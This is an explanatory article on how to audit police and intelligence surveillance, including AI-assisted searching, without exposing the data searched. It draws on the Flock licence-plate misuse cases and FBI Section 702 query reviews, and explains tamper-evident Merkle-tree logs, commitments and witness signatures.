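# Auditing AI-Assisted Surveillance Without Exposing the Surveillance Data

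## What an audit of surveillance has to prove

Auditing surveillance means checking whether an organisation that searches or classifies other people's data follows the rules that bind it. Police forces, intelligence agencies and AI companies all do this searching, and they increasingly leave the reading to AI. Inspectors usually check compliance by reading the records of past searches. Those records name the people the organisation looked at, so the inspector intrudes on those people a second time, and a leak can alert the targets of live investigations.

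Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked out ways to prove a fact about a document without revealing it. Chip makers now sell processors that can run a program on data the machine's owner cannot read. Researchers have begun to combine these tools so that an outsider can check surveillance without seeing the data collected. The outsider has to establish several separate things, and how much the tools help depends on which one.

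### One officer's searches

Milwaukee's police department has used cameras from the company Flock Safety since 2022. The cameras photograph the licence plate of each passing vehicle, and police can search the pictures for up to 30 days, according to Kilmer of the news site Urban Milwaukee. To find out where a car has been, an officer logs in under their own name, enters the plate and gives a reason.

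In February 2026 prosecutors charged a Milwaukee police officer, Josue Ayala, with misusing the Flock camera system. The details come from the criminal complaint, as reported in *Milwaukee officer charged in flock camera misuse* (Luthern and Clarey, 2026). In two months of 2025 Ayala searched the plate of a person he was dating 124 times and that of the person's former partner 55 times. He always gave only "investigation" as his reason, but there was no investigation. He pleaded guilty to attempted misconduct in public office, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced him to a year's probation and a $500 fine (FOX6 News, *Flock search misuse*, 2026).

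The roles in this case recur wherever someone wants to check surveillance. The **monitor** searches or classifies the data, here the police department acting through Ayala. The **subjects** are the people whose data is searched, here the two drivers. The **data holder** stores the data, which in Milwaukee is Flock, the company that runs the platform. The **auditor** checks the monitor. One of the drivers did this first, then police detectives, and now the city's Fire and Police Commission will review a random sample of searches. Sometimes one organisation is both monitor and data holder, as when an AI lab screens its own users' conversations, so no independent company stands between the searcher and the data.

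**Scope** is what the monitor may look for, in whose data and for what purpose. For example, Milwaukee's rules allowed Flock searches only for "bona fide law enforcement purposes". An **audit log** records each search, usually including who ran it, when, on what and why.

### Why reading the records is a costly audit

One of the drivers caught Ayala after the department's own checks had failed to. The driver typed their own plate into HaveIBeenFlocked.com, a website that collects the Flock audit logs police release under open-records laws, saw Ayala's repeated searches, and complained. Detectives went through his log entries only after that complaint.

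This apparent success for public logs depended on a police mistake. Some departments had released their logs without blacking out the plates, and a single log could include searches by thousands of other departments. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that the site held more than 2.3 million plates and tens of millions of searches, many of them from active investigations. Anyone could type in a plate, so the site that warned a Milwaukee driver about a stalking officer could also have warned a suspect that detectives were looking for his car.

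The logs then became less informative. Flock targeted the site's web hosts and sharply cut the information in its own audit logs. According to records that 404 Media obtained, a police intelligence centre in the Houston area told officers to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons for searching, guidance that Ayala's one-word entries would have met.

A confidential audit avoids leaking the surveillance data, but someone still has to read it. The best-documented example concerns Section 702, an American law that allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The collection also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI may search it for an American by name under certain conditions. For each such search, the FBI must record the search term, the date, who ran it and a written statement of the facts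 that justify it.

*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, reports that Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,089 of these FBI searches from the year to April 2025 and found 127 that broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent. To do this, the lawyers had to learn whom the FBI was interested in and why for thousands of searches. The inspector general's staff did not assess individual searches and relied on the lawyers' findings. Every extra layer of audit must either read the files again or rely on the earlier review. Reviewing every search is also a recent practice. In 2023 the court that supervises the programme noted that reviewers had seen only a fraction of the searches, so serious violations could have gone unnoticed.

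When the auditor is the general public, it cannot be allowed to read the surveillance records. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) studies the sealed court orders that American police use to get customer data from technology companies. A target who learned of an order could change her behaviour and ruin the investigation. Because the public includes criminals, the paper treats it as an adversary. Yet the public also has the strongest claim to an account of the surveillance. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose complaints prompted the research, had observed that courts often forget to unseal orders and that neither Congress nor the public can tell how much surveillance goes on.

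### Five claims

"The surveillance followed the rules" is too vague a statement for anyone to prove. It breaks down into five claims, each of which can be false while the others are true:

1. **Authorisation.** Someone with the power to permit the search permitted it.
2. **Scope.** The search stayed within what the permission covered.
3. **Completeness.** The log holds every search.
4. **Program.** The software that ran, with its settings, was the software the monitor described.
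5. **Output.** Nothing left the system except what the rules allow out.

Forgery is the crudest failure of authorisation. Frankle and colleagues cite a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Most failures are more ordinary. Of the FBI's 127 improper searches, 49 met the legal standard but lacked the lawyer's approval that Congress made compulsory in April 2024, and nearly half of those came in the first two months of the rule.

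Ayala's case is a failure of scope. He had a valid login, and the department let its officers search for plates, but he had no police purpose. A log entry with a real officer, a real plate and the word "investigation" looks much the same whether or not the investigation exists. Some scope failures are easier to detect. In 12 of the FBI searches, a lawyer had approved the search with limits, such as a restriction to certain case files, and the user ran it without them. A computer could catch that by comparing the approved search with the one that ran. To catch Ayala, it would need to compare the log with an outside record, such as a list of open cases.

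Completeness is the hardest claim to test, because the records that would show a failure are the ones missing. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of an "advanced filter function" in an FBI system. An agent reading a foreign target's communications could pick a name from a list of the target's contacts and read that person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so nobody counted or audited these searches, and agents probably skipped the required approvals and written reasons.

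Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* points out that the official totals of 5,518 searches for Americans in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025 therefore omit an unknown number of searches. The department told the court it had no historical data with which to judge the missing ones. The article argues for requiring warrants, but this point rests on the government's own admissions. The omission also affects how to interpret the 98.6 per cent figure, which covers searches the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans, because the filter was running for much of the same year. In March 2026 the court objected to tools that agencies had built for analysts to process messages, according to a New York Times report quoted in The American Prospect (2026).

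Vendors tend to address whether logs can be altered rather than whether every search is logged. *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* (The Marshall Project, 2026) reports a Flock spokesperson's claim that officers cannot hide their tracks because nobody can change the company's logs after the fact. Even if that is true, it protects only existing entries and would not reveal a search that was never logged.

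The program claim is about the system itself. Arlington Heights, a suburb of Chicago, worried that Flock's platform settings might let outside agencies search its cameras without its permission or knowledge, so it wrote penalties of $22,000 to $70,000 per incident into its contract. A town in that position could inspect every search by its own officers and find nothing wrong, even if a setting it had never seen made its description of the system false.

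Failures of output are often simple, and both individual officers and whole agencies commit them. In San Jose, an officer looked up a vehicle from his personal phone and sent its location to his cousin, a domestic violence suspect, who then tracked down his accuser (Putman, 2026, *Calif. officer fired for giving ALPR location data to domestic violence suspect*). Virginia's crime commission found 20 agencies passing plate data to police in other states and nine giving federal agencies continuous access, although state law forbids both. The unredacted logs on HaveIBeenFlocked.com are also a failure of output, since an audit can expose data too.

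### What AI changes

A plate search begins when an officer types in a plate. The log then has one entry for one search, and there is one officer to question about it afterwards. AI complicates each part of this.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, explains how a search engine built on a language model works. The model converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores these lists as an index. When someone asks a question, the model converts it in the same way and returns the documents whose numbers are closest. The system has therefore processed every document in the database, whoever it concerns, before anyone asks a question, and a search can return a document that contains none of the question's words. The note infers that tools recently approved at American intelligence agencies work roughly like this, but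 this is an educated guess because most of the technical detail in the official documents is redacted.

Scale also creates a harm that no single log entry shows. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said in February 2026 that powerful AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave a court the example of merging millions of public camera feeds into live tracking of a whole population. Both men were arguing Anthropic's side of a dispute with the Defense Department over limits on the use of its models. Still, if each search is lawful but the combination is intrusive, an audit that checks searches one at a time will pass them all. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) argues more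 broadly that language models erode the rules meant to protect Americans' civil liberties.

AI also makes the scope of surveillance easier to change. A license plate database can answer only a few kinds of question, but an AI classifier follows instructions written in ordinary sentences. If someone edits the instruction, a model that flags conversations about making nerve agents will flag support for a political party instead. Because the software, the data and the people with access all stay the same, an outsider would see no difference unless the instruction were fixed in some checkable way.

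People can interpret an instruction more broadly without editing it. Proof that a system obeyed its instructions is worth little if the instructions permit almost anything. OpenAI's March 2026 contract with the Defense Department rules out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information and says the Department shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance. The Just Security article urges Congress to ask what those two words mean.

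Another question is whether a machine reading the data counts as access. The NSA (2024), the American signals-intelligence agency, excludes "processing" from its definition of a query. Processing includes any "machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" what the agency has collected under Section 702. The exemption ends when the machine presents information to a person, or uses it for an investigation without a person involved.

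The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved these rules in 2023. It reasoned that privacy suffers when someone inspects or uses a message, and that sorted data has no effect on privacy until then. In 2024 it extended this reasoning to a CIA tool that mines data as it arrives but returns results only when an analyst chooses to include the tool in a query. The court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) records that the NSA's 2025 querying procedures, which contain its definition of a query, were identical to ones the court had already approved.

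The Texas note defends this position with a test it calls human observability, under which a machine's action deserves extra scrutiny only if the action itself makes private information visible to someone. The test has considerable merit, since an analyst must still justify a query before seeing anything, and the court thought that automated sorting might even increase privacy. But what the analyst sees can depend on labels the machine has already attached to everybody's messages, and the rule requiring a written reason for every query does not cover the labelling. An auditor working from the query log could not tell whether the machine had sorted messages by subject or by the sender's religion. This matters as much for completeness as the FBI's filter did, though here the gap is in the approved rules.

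The legal position is unsettled. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance continues under court certifications that run until March 2027, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check*. The privacy group EPIC has sued to obtain the court opinion that allows the programme to continue.

### The building blocks

Six tools do most of the work in the systems that try to prove the five claims.

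A **hash function** turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing one character of the file changes the code completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. An auditor who kept yesterday's code for a log can tell whether anyone has since altered yesterday's entries.

A **digital signature** is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows who approved a document and that the document has not changed since. The Brooklyn prosecutor's forged orders would have failed this check unless he had stolen the judges' keys.

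A **commitment** is a published code that fixes a document's content without revealing it. MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* explains that if a court later releases a secret order, anyone can use the commitment to confirm that it is the same order, and if the court never does, the public can still see that an order remains sealed. A commitment cannot show that the document was true when it was written, or that every document has a commitment. Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone cannot make a log match real events.

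A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Police could use one to prove that their request to a company matches a judge's order, without showing the public either document.

**Multi-party computation** lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. Frankle and colleagues designed a version that federal judges could use to answer questions such as how many of them ordered data from Google more than ten times, without any court disclosing its own cases to the others.

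A **secure enclave**, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. The hardware can issue an **attestation**, a signed statement identifying the exact code the enclave is running, which is direct evidence about the program claim. The guarantee depends on the chip being secure and its manufacturer being trustworthy.

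## Logs that reveal tampering

When a company like Flock says that nobody can change its logs, outsiders have to trust the company, because whoever runs an ordinary database can usually edit it. A tamper-evident log removes much of the need for that trust. The operator can still edit a record, but anyone who kept a code computed from the log before the edit can detect the change.

### From a chain to a tree

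The simplest design is a hash chain. The operator hashes the first record to get a code, then hashes each later record together with the code before it, so each code depends on every record up to that point. Suppose a police department runs eight searches in a day and sends the eighth code to an auditor that evening. If someone later edits record 3, every code from the third onwards changes, and the eighth no longer matches the auditor's copy.

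A chain is inefficient for checking a single record. To confirm that record 5 is in the log, the auditor must start from the fourth code and recompute every code after it, which requires material from records 6, 7 and 8. In a log of a million searches, one check could take hundreds of thousands of steps.

The Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, does the same job in far fewer steps. The operator hashes each record separately to get a row of codes, the "leaves". Then they hash the leaves in pairs, hash the resulting codes in pairs, and continue until one code is left, the root. With eight searches, the tree looks like this:

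```
                    root
              /              \
          h1234              h5678
         /     \            /     \
       h12     h34        h56     h78
      /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
```

To prove that record 5 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the record and three codes: h6, h78 and h1234. The auditor then does the following:

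1. Hash record 5 to get h5.
2. Hash h5 with h6 to get h56.
3. Hash h56 with h78 to get h5678.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the root.

If the two match, record 5 was in the log when the operator computed the root, because nobody can feasibly find a different record that leads to the same result. This is an **inclusion proof**. Doubling the log adds only one code to the proof, so a log of a million records needs about 20.

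*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies one widely used kind of log. The operator puts a 0 in front of each record before hashing it and a 1 in front of each pair of codes. Without these prefixes, someone could join two codes together and pass them off as a record. The operator then signs the root together with the time and the number of records, so it cannot later deny having issued that root.

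### Proving that today's log extends yesterday's

An inclusion proof covers one record. The auditor also needs a **consistency proof**, which shows that nobody has rewritten the rest of the log since the last visit.

Suppose the log held six records yesterday and holds eight today. When the number of records is not a power of two, the tree splits at the largest power of two below it, so six records divide into four and two. Yesterday's root was therefore the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator now sends the auditor h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor hashes h1234 with h56, which should give yesterday's root, then hashes h56 with h78 and hashes h1234 with the result, which should give today's root. If someone had deleted record 3 overnight, the operator could not find any codes that produce both roots.

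For a million records, the proof takes at most 21 codes, and the auditor reads none of the records. A police department could therefore give the proof every day to people who must never see its searches.

The proof works only if the auditor kept yesterday's root. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* warns that if there is no history of old roots, an operator could alter a record and recalculate the whole tree without leaving a trace. It advises operators to share their roots widely and users to store copies.

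### Two logs for two audiences

A dishonest operator could also keep two logs. A police department could show its civilian commission a log that omits an officer's improper searches, and show a court a log that includes them. Entries would only be added to each log, never changed or removed, so each audience would see valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing methods do not detect this, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

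However, an operator who has started two versions of the log can never merge them. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* describes this property, which cryptographers call fork consistency. Once two users have seen different logs, their roots will always differ. If the commission and the court compare roots for the same number of records even once, they will find the fraud, and the operator's signature on both roots will prove who committed it.

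The only defence is therefore to compare roots, and that should not depend on two audiences talking to each other by chance. One solution is to publish every root where everyone sees the same copy, such as in a newspaper. Another is to appoint witnesses, independent organisations that each remember the last root they signed. When the operator presents a new root, a witness checks the consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one.

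Auditors then accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. If four of five witnesses must sign each root, an operator needs eight signatures to get two conflicting roots accepted, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. Witnesses handle only codes, so a police department could appoint a university, a newspaper and a defence lawyers' association without revealing anything about its investigations except the number of log entries.

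### The working precedent: web certificates

Logs of this kind already protect most web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's site presents a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the site's identity. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a certificate for the bank's address to an impostor. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, authorities enter the certificates they issue in public Merkle tree logs. The logs do not prevent bad certificates, but the bank can watch them for certificates it never asked for, much as the Milwaukee driver found Ayala's searches of their own plate.

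Chrome enforces the system by rejecting certificates that lack signed receipts from log operators, so an authority that skips the logs sells a certificate that doesn't work in Chrome. Each receipt is a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed time. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. At least two of the receipts must come from separate operators.

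A receipt is only a promise, so somebody has to check that operators keep it. Google at first required every certificate to appear in at least one log that Google ran. *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) reports that Chrome began auditing receipts in March 2021 and that Google dropped the requirement the following year.

Certificate logs are getting cheaper to run. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, announced that it would shut down its old-style logs in February 2026 in favour of a simpler "static" design (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Feisty Duck reports that the first static log costs about $10,000 a year to run. A city's search log would be far smaller, so cost is unlikely to stop a police department from keeping one. Finding independent log operators is harder. The *Embedded SCT distribution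 dashboard* shows that, apart from Let's Encrypt, most authorities still rely mainly on logs run by Google and two certificate companies, DigiCert and Sectigo.

The second change makes logging part of the certificate itself. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a design in which an authority signs one root covering up to millions of certificates, and a site's certificate is a proof of inclusion under that root. An authority could not issue a certificate without logging it. Google is testing the design with the internet company Cloudflare, plans the first public certificates for early 2027, and expects to admit more authorities later that year.

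Certificate logs were incomplete for years. Until June 2026, DigiCert kept some customers' certificates out of the logs at their request because the site names in them were private. It stopped because Google now requires certificate authorities to log every public certificate, and DigiCert tells customers who want secrecy to use private certificates instead. Police have the same privacy problem with every log entry, and they have no equivalent of a private certificate.

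### Logging searches without publishing them

The department can put commitments in the tree instead of the searches themselves. It hashes each search record, logs the hash and keeps the record. But a plain hash is not enough to hide a record, because search records are easy to guess.

A man who wonders whether the police have looked up his car knows his own plate and can guess that the reason given was "investigation". If the force has 1,000 officers and the log gives times to the minute, there are about 526 million possible records for a year. A single graphics card can hash them all within seconds, and he can then check whether any result appears in the log. Publishing only the root does not fully solve this, because the inclusion proof for record 5 contains h6, the hash of somebody else's search.

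The department therefore hashes each record together with random padding, a long random number that it keeps secret. With 128 bits of padding, someone trying to guess a record would have to test about 3 × 10³⁸ possible paddings for each guess, which is infeasible. To open an entry for an authorised auditor, the department hands over the record, its padding and the inclusion proof. The auditor recomputes the hash and can be sure that the department has not swapped the record for a more flattering one.

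Padding also helps with deletion. If the law requires the department to erase an old record, it can destroy the record and its padding, and the code left in the tree will reveal nothing about the record. But a department could also destroy the padding for an awkward search and claim it was lost, so the rules need to treat any entry the department cannot open as a violation unless a deletion rule covers it.

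Once the department has published the root, an auditor can pick entry numbers at random, and the department must open those entries while the rest stay private. If one search in a hundred breaks the rules in a way a reader would recognise, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such search, however long the log is.

Sampling is much less likely to catch a single abusive officer. In a log of a million searches, the same sample would have only about a 5% chance of including any of Ayala's 179 searches. The auditor would also have to notice something wrong with an entry that gave "investigation" as its reason.

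### DeepMind's plan for hospital records

In March 2017 the AI company DeepMind proposed a log like this for medical data. DeepMind held NHS patients' records because its app Streams alerted hospital staff to possible kidney injuries. Suleyman and Laurie (2017), in *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit*, promised a ledger that would record each use of a piece of patient data and the reason for it, such as checking a blood test against the NHS's kidney injury algorithm. The ledger would use the same kind of tree as the certificate standard, which Laurie co-wrote. Hospitals would check the ledger in real time and could set alarms for unusual uses.

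The plan's "No blind spots" section said that the idea "falls apart" if anyone can use data without the ledger recording it. DeepMind would therefore have to show that no other software was touching the data, which is a much larger project than building a Merkle tree. Suleyman and Laurie proposed mathematical proofs about the code, expert audits of the code and data centres, and research into trustworthy hardware.

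The ledger seems never to have run on patient records. IF, the design firm that built prototypes of the audit screens, reports in *DeepMind Health* that they used only fictional data and that patients found the full log overwhelming. The prototype that reached hospitals was a device for checking staff identity cards. In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) published DeepMind's statement that it was still developing the audit. That November DeepMind announced that Streams would move to Google Health. Google decided to close the app in 2021, by which time nearly all the hospitals had reportedly stopped using it (Olsen, in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*).

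It is also unclear how much the ledger would have helped with the controversy around Streams. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law by giving DeepMind patient details to test the app. Even if the ledger had recorded every test accurately, the transfer would still have been unlawful.

### What the tree cannot detect

Of the five claims, a tamper-evident log helps most with authorisation. If approvals, such as those the FBI's lawyers must give, are logged too, an auditor can check whether a root published before the search already covered the approval. Nobody can then write an approval after the search and backdate it undetected.

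The log offers partial evidence about which program ran. A monitor that uses an AI classifier can log a commitment to each version of the classifier's instructions. If someone rewrites the instructions, the monitor must either log the new version, which an auditor can ask to see, or run unlogged instructions. But the log cannot show which version ran, and it provides no evidence about the system's output unless the system logs that too.

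Scope is harder to audit, because the log preserves whatever reason the officer typed, even a false one. Preserving a false reason has some value, since the officer cannot replace it with a better one after a complaint. Requiring each search to cite a case number would help more, because an auditor could check the number against open cases. An officer could still cite a real case unrelated to the search.

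The method's most serious weakness is that it can't detect a search that was never logged. A Merkle tree proves only that nobody has removed an entry since the operator published a root that covers it. Even if the FBI had kept its search log in a Merkle tree, every proof would have passed while its agents' use of the "advanced filter function" went unrecorded. An operator can also drop an entry undetected between the search and the next published root, so it should publish roots often.

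### Making unlogged searches harder

The most promising remedy copies the way browsers reject certificates that lack a receipt. When a separate company holds the data, it can refuse to run a search until it receives an inclusion proof for the log entry, but this works only if the company is willing to refuse.

*SAMPL*, a 2019 design for auditing court-ordered surveillance by Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues, criticises earlier work, including that of Frankle and colleagues, for relying on agencies to log their own activity and on companies to report dishonest logging. It argues that agencies forget and companies fear retaliation. Its design sends every request and reply through an independent enforcer, such as an inspector general, who checks them before passing them on. But the enforcer can check only the requests sent through it, and the paper also cites a Justice Department finding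 that phone company employees gave the FBI records in response to verbal and emailed requests, with no legal process.

Encryption can close off that route. The data holder encrypts each record and gives the keys to someone else. To read a record, an officer must first log the search and send the inclusion proof to the keyholder, who checks it against a root that the witnesses have signed and then releases the key. Anyone who skips the log gets only encrypted data, which the data holder cannot decrypt for them. If each key is split among several keyholders, no single keyholder can be bribed or pressured into opening a record.

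Systems often keep a decryption key in memory to save time, so one key request may cover several reads. Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, which describes a tamper-evident log of staff access to business customers' data, warns customers of this limitation in their own key records. A keyholder also cannot control what happens to a record after someone decrypts it.

AI search makes the problem worse. The engine indexes every document in advance, so the keyholder would have to release the keys to the whole database at the start, and the log would contain one accurate entry for the indexing. After that, the engine can answer questions from the index without requesting another key, so the keyholder can no longer force anyone to log those questions.

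Auditors can also look for missing entries. They can run test searches through every feature of a system and ask for the inclusion proof of each one. Testing the FBI's filter would have exposed the gap, if the auditors had known the filter existed. Auditors can also work backwards from the results of a search, as Chrome's auditing does from receipts. If an arrest report mentions a plate search, a defence lawyer can demand its log entry. That would do little to expose an officer like Ayala, whose searches were for his own use and would never have appeared in a police report.

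## What search logs have caught in policing and intelligence

Police forces and intelligence agencies mostly record searches in ordinary databases rather than tamper-evident logs. These records have still led to dozens of dismissals and arrests. The best public evidence comes from Flock Safety's log, which police, journalists and campaigners have all searched for misuse, and the FBI's log of its Section 702 searches, which government lawyers review.

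### What a Flock log entry holds

About 7,000 law enforcement agencies use Flock, whose more than 120,000 cameras record some 20 billion plate scans a month, according to Washington Post reporting carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Agencies can share their cameras, so an officer in one town can search thousands of other towns' cameras at once.

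One search can leave entries in three kinds of log. The fields below come mainly from Flock Safety's description of its search form and from *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide by HaveIBeenFlocked, the campaign site that the Milwaukee driver used.

| Log | Searches it covers | Who can read it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation log | Those by the agency's own officers | The agency | Officer, plate, time, type of offence, any case number and typed reason |
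| Network log | Those by other agencies that reached this agency's cameras | The agency that owns the cameras | Searching agency, time, number of cameras; officer and plate now hidden |
| Public log | Those an agency chooses to publish on its web page | Anyone | A code instead of the officer's name, time, number of cameras, reason |

None of the listed fields records what a search found. That matters more as Flock adds AI. The network log has a field for a "text prompt", because officers can describe a vehicle in ordinary words instead of typing a plate. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, describes a "Convoy Search" that finds vehicles often seen together. It objects that such tools generate suspicion instead of helping police follow up on suspicion they already have. If an officer runs a convoy search on one car and it returns five others, the entry would presumably hold only the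 plate that the officer typed. The other five drivers would then find no record of that search under their own plates, even in a complete, unredacted log.

After the HaveIBeenFlocked disclosures, Flock removed information from its network log, which used to show the officer's name and the plate, as 404 Media found. Both fields were removed on 11 December 2025, according to a police officer's reply to a records request quoted in HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. By the summer of 2026, Flock had also removed the reasons officers typed for their searches, according to WDRB's *Flock alters system tracking transparency while shadow of alleged misuse cases expands*. Flock told WDRB that activists had used the logs to identify undercover officers and publish their contact details beside live investigations, and that nearly 200 police leaders had complained.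 The agency that runs a search keeps the full entry.

That concern is serious, and the search reasons typed into the log could expose the public as well. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* describes an entry in which Houston police had put a person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history, which the system copied to more than 3,000 agencies. But hiding the fields also removed a useful check. A nationwide search leaves an entry with every agency whose cameras it reaches, so the searching department is not the only one with a record of it. An agency that wants to check another department's search now has to contact that department, quote the entry's ID number and rely on the answer.

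A more basic problem is that entries in the public logs may change after publication. HaveIBeenFlocked's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* reports that a reader who downloaded the same logs repeatedly found that entries had changed between downloads. Flock Safety says that audit records "cannot simply be erased". Both could be true, because entries can be edited without being erased. A published root would show whether anyone had altered them.

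### Who has caught whom

The Washington Post reported in August 2026 that at least 50 officers had faced accusations, charges or convictions for misusing plate readers, and it soon confirmed more than a dozen more cases. InvestigateTV, whose reporting WDRB carried, listed more than 70. Many of the accused had looked up partners, former partners or relatives. Internal audits were credited with uncovering most of InvestigateTV's cases.

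The evidence for internal audits is strongest in Georgia. Savannah's police department fired six employees, four of them officers, over searches for friends and family and for letting an outside officer use the city's cameras. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that the department told the Associated Press it learned of the misuse through Flock's audit function. The same week, the sheriff of Bibb County arrested three former deputies and credited the same tool, according to Kantra (2026) in the consumer magazine Techlicious. However, Flock had kept search logs for years, and *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes the firings and arrests as following public outcry at local government meetings.

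Outsiders have found cases that departments overlooked. Van Pelt writes in *Sunlight for the Surveillers* that an officer in Joplin, Missouri, left the force after citizens spotted suspicious patterns in published logs, which official oversight had missed for fourteen months. Van Pelt runs HaveIBeenFlocked and has a stake in this claim. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing over license plate readers, lists a Florida deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. Reporters had noticed the pattern in his department's audit data.

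Public logs have also led to changes in what the system allows. Journalists used them to show that local police were running searches for federal immigration agents, and that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had an abortion. 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* reports that Flock then stopped agencies in other states from searching cameras in California, Illinois and Virginia. The logs may not have been the only cause in Virginia, which had just passed a new law. No publicly known internal audit has led to a change that large, perhaps because departments look for officers who break policy and seldom question the policy itself.

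Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, sees the scandals as a success. "It's that Flock actually found cops that abused their power," he told the Post. Flock Safety adds that bad officers would behave as badly without the technology and would be less likely to get caught. They plausibly would be harder to catch, since nobody logs it when an officer follows an ex-partner by car. But it is doubtful that they would behave as badly, because searching for a plate 124 times is much easier than following a car 124 times.

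It is unknown whether the logs deter anyone. They did not deter the officers in these cases, who searched under their own names in a system that records every search, but officers who were deterred would not appear in the news. The ACLU (2026) points out that arrests cannot establish the tool's success rate. Without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether audits catch 95 per cent of them or 5 per cent.

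### Three hundred searches in San Francisco

California forbids its police to share license plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. In May 2026 the San Francisco Police Department ran a routine audit of its Flock network and found 299 searches over about a year that had broken this rule. They made up 0.005 per cent of all searches, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. That percentage implies a total of about six million searches.

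Analysts from the Western States Information Network, not San Francisco police, ran the searches at the request of other agencies, according to the police chief's account in the minutes of the San Francisco Police Commission's *June 17, 2026 Regular Meeting* (2026). The searches went through the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a state body with permission to use the city's cameras. The analysts said they did not know about the California law. The department ended both organisations' access.

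The San Francisco Police Department notice *26-011 ALPR Data Searches* tells officers that the department's plate-reader systems cannot share information with federal or out-of-state agencies. This was true only in the sense that those agencies had no logins. They could still get information through an authorised Californian account. Only the content of the log entries revealed this, because some entries named the federal agencies that had requested the information.

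The audit caught people who did not know they should hide anything. An analyst who knew the law could have left the agency's name out of the typed reason, and the search would have looked like the other six million. If network logs no longer show typed reasons, as WDRB reports, the same audit may now miss even an honest analyst's entry.

The audit could not establish what harm the searches did. The chief told the commission that the department did not know which queries had produced a hit, and "therefore, we don't know what was actually disseminated", as quoted in KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026). Of the five claims, the log revealed a failure of scope but could not be used to check output.

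Flock's spokesman said of the logs, "This is how accountability is designed to work." That is partly fair, but the requests went to between 531 and 763 other agencies at the same time, and each should have had the same entries in its own log. It was also the second such problem in the city. *Feds 'improperly' accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) cites a San Francisco Standard report that out-of-state agencies had accessed the city's data 1.6 million times in 2024 and 2025.

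Techdirt's *Cops Continue To Prove They Can’t Be Trusted With Surveillance Tech* (2026) wrongly blames the city's own officers for the 299 searches, but it is right that an audit checking only for forbidden agencies would not detect an officer tracking a former girlfriend. The audit therefore does not show that the remaining 99.995 per cent of searches were proper.

### "LMAO", "idk" and the drop-down menu

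Flock requires a reason for every search, and until late 2025 officers could type anything. *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examines search logs that the group obtained through a public-records request. On 7 May 2025 an officer in Goshen, Indiana, searched 6,474 networks containing 82,413 cameras and gave the reason "idk". Two months later an officer in Lake County, Indiana, searched more than 19,000 cameras and gave the reason "LMAO".

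Tech Times UK's *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities. His Reason* (2026) lists more of the reasons officers gave for searches, including "Hehe", "blah" and "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone". The analysis found dozens of entries like these, and more than 6,300 searches by over 30 agencies with the reason "TBD". Some of the departments told the EFF they had counselled the officers, and others promised to investigate or review the searches.

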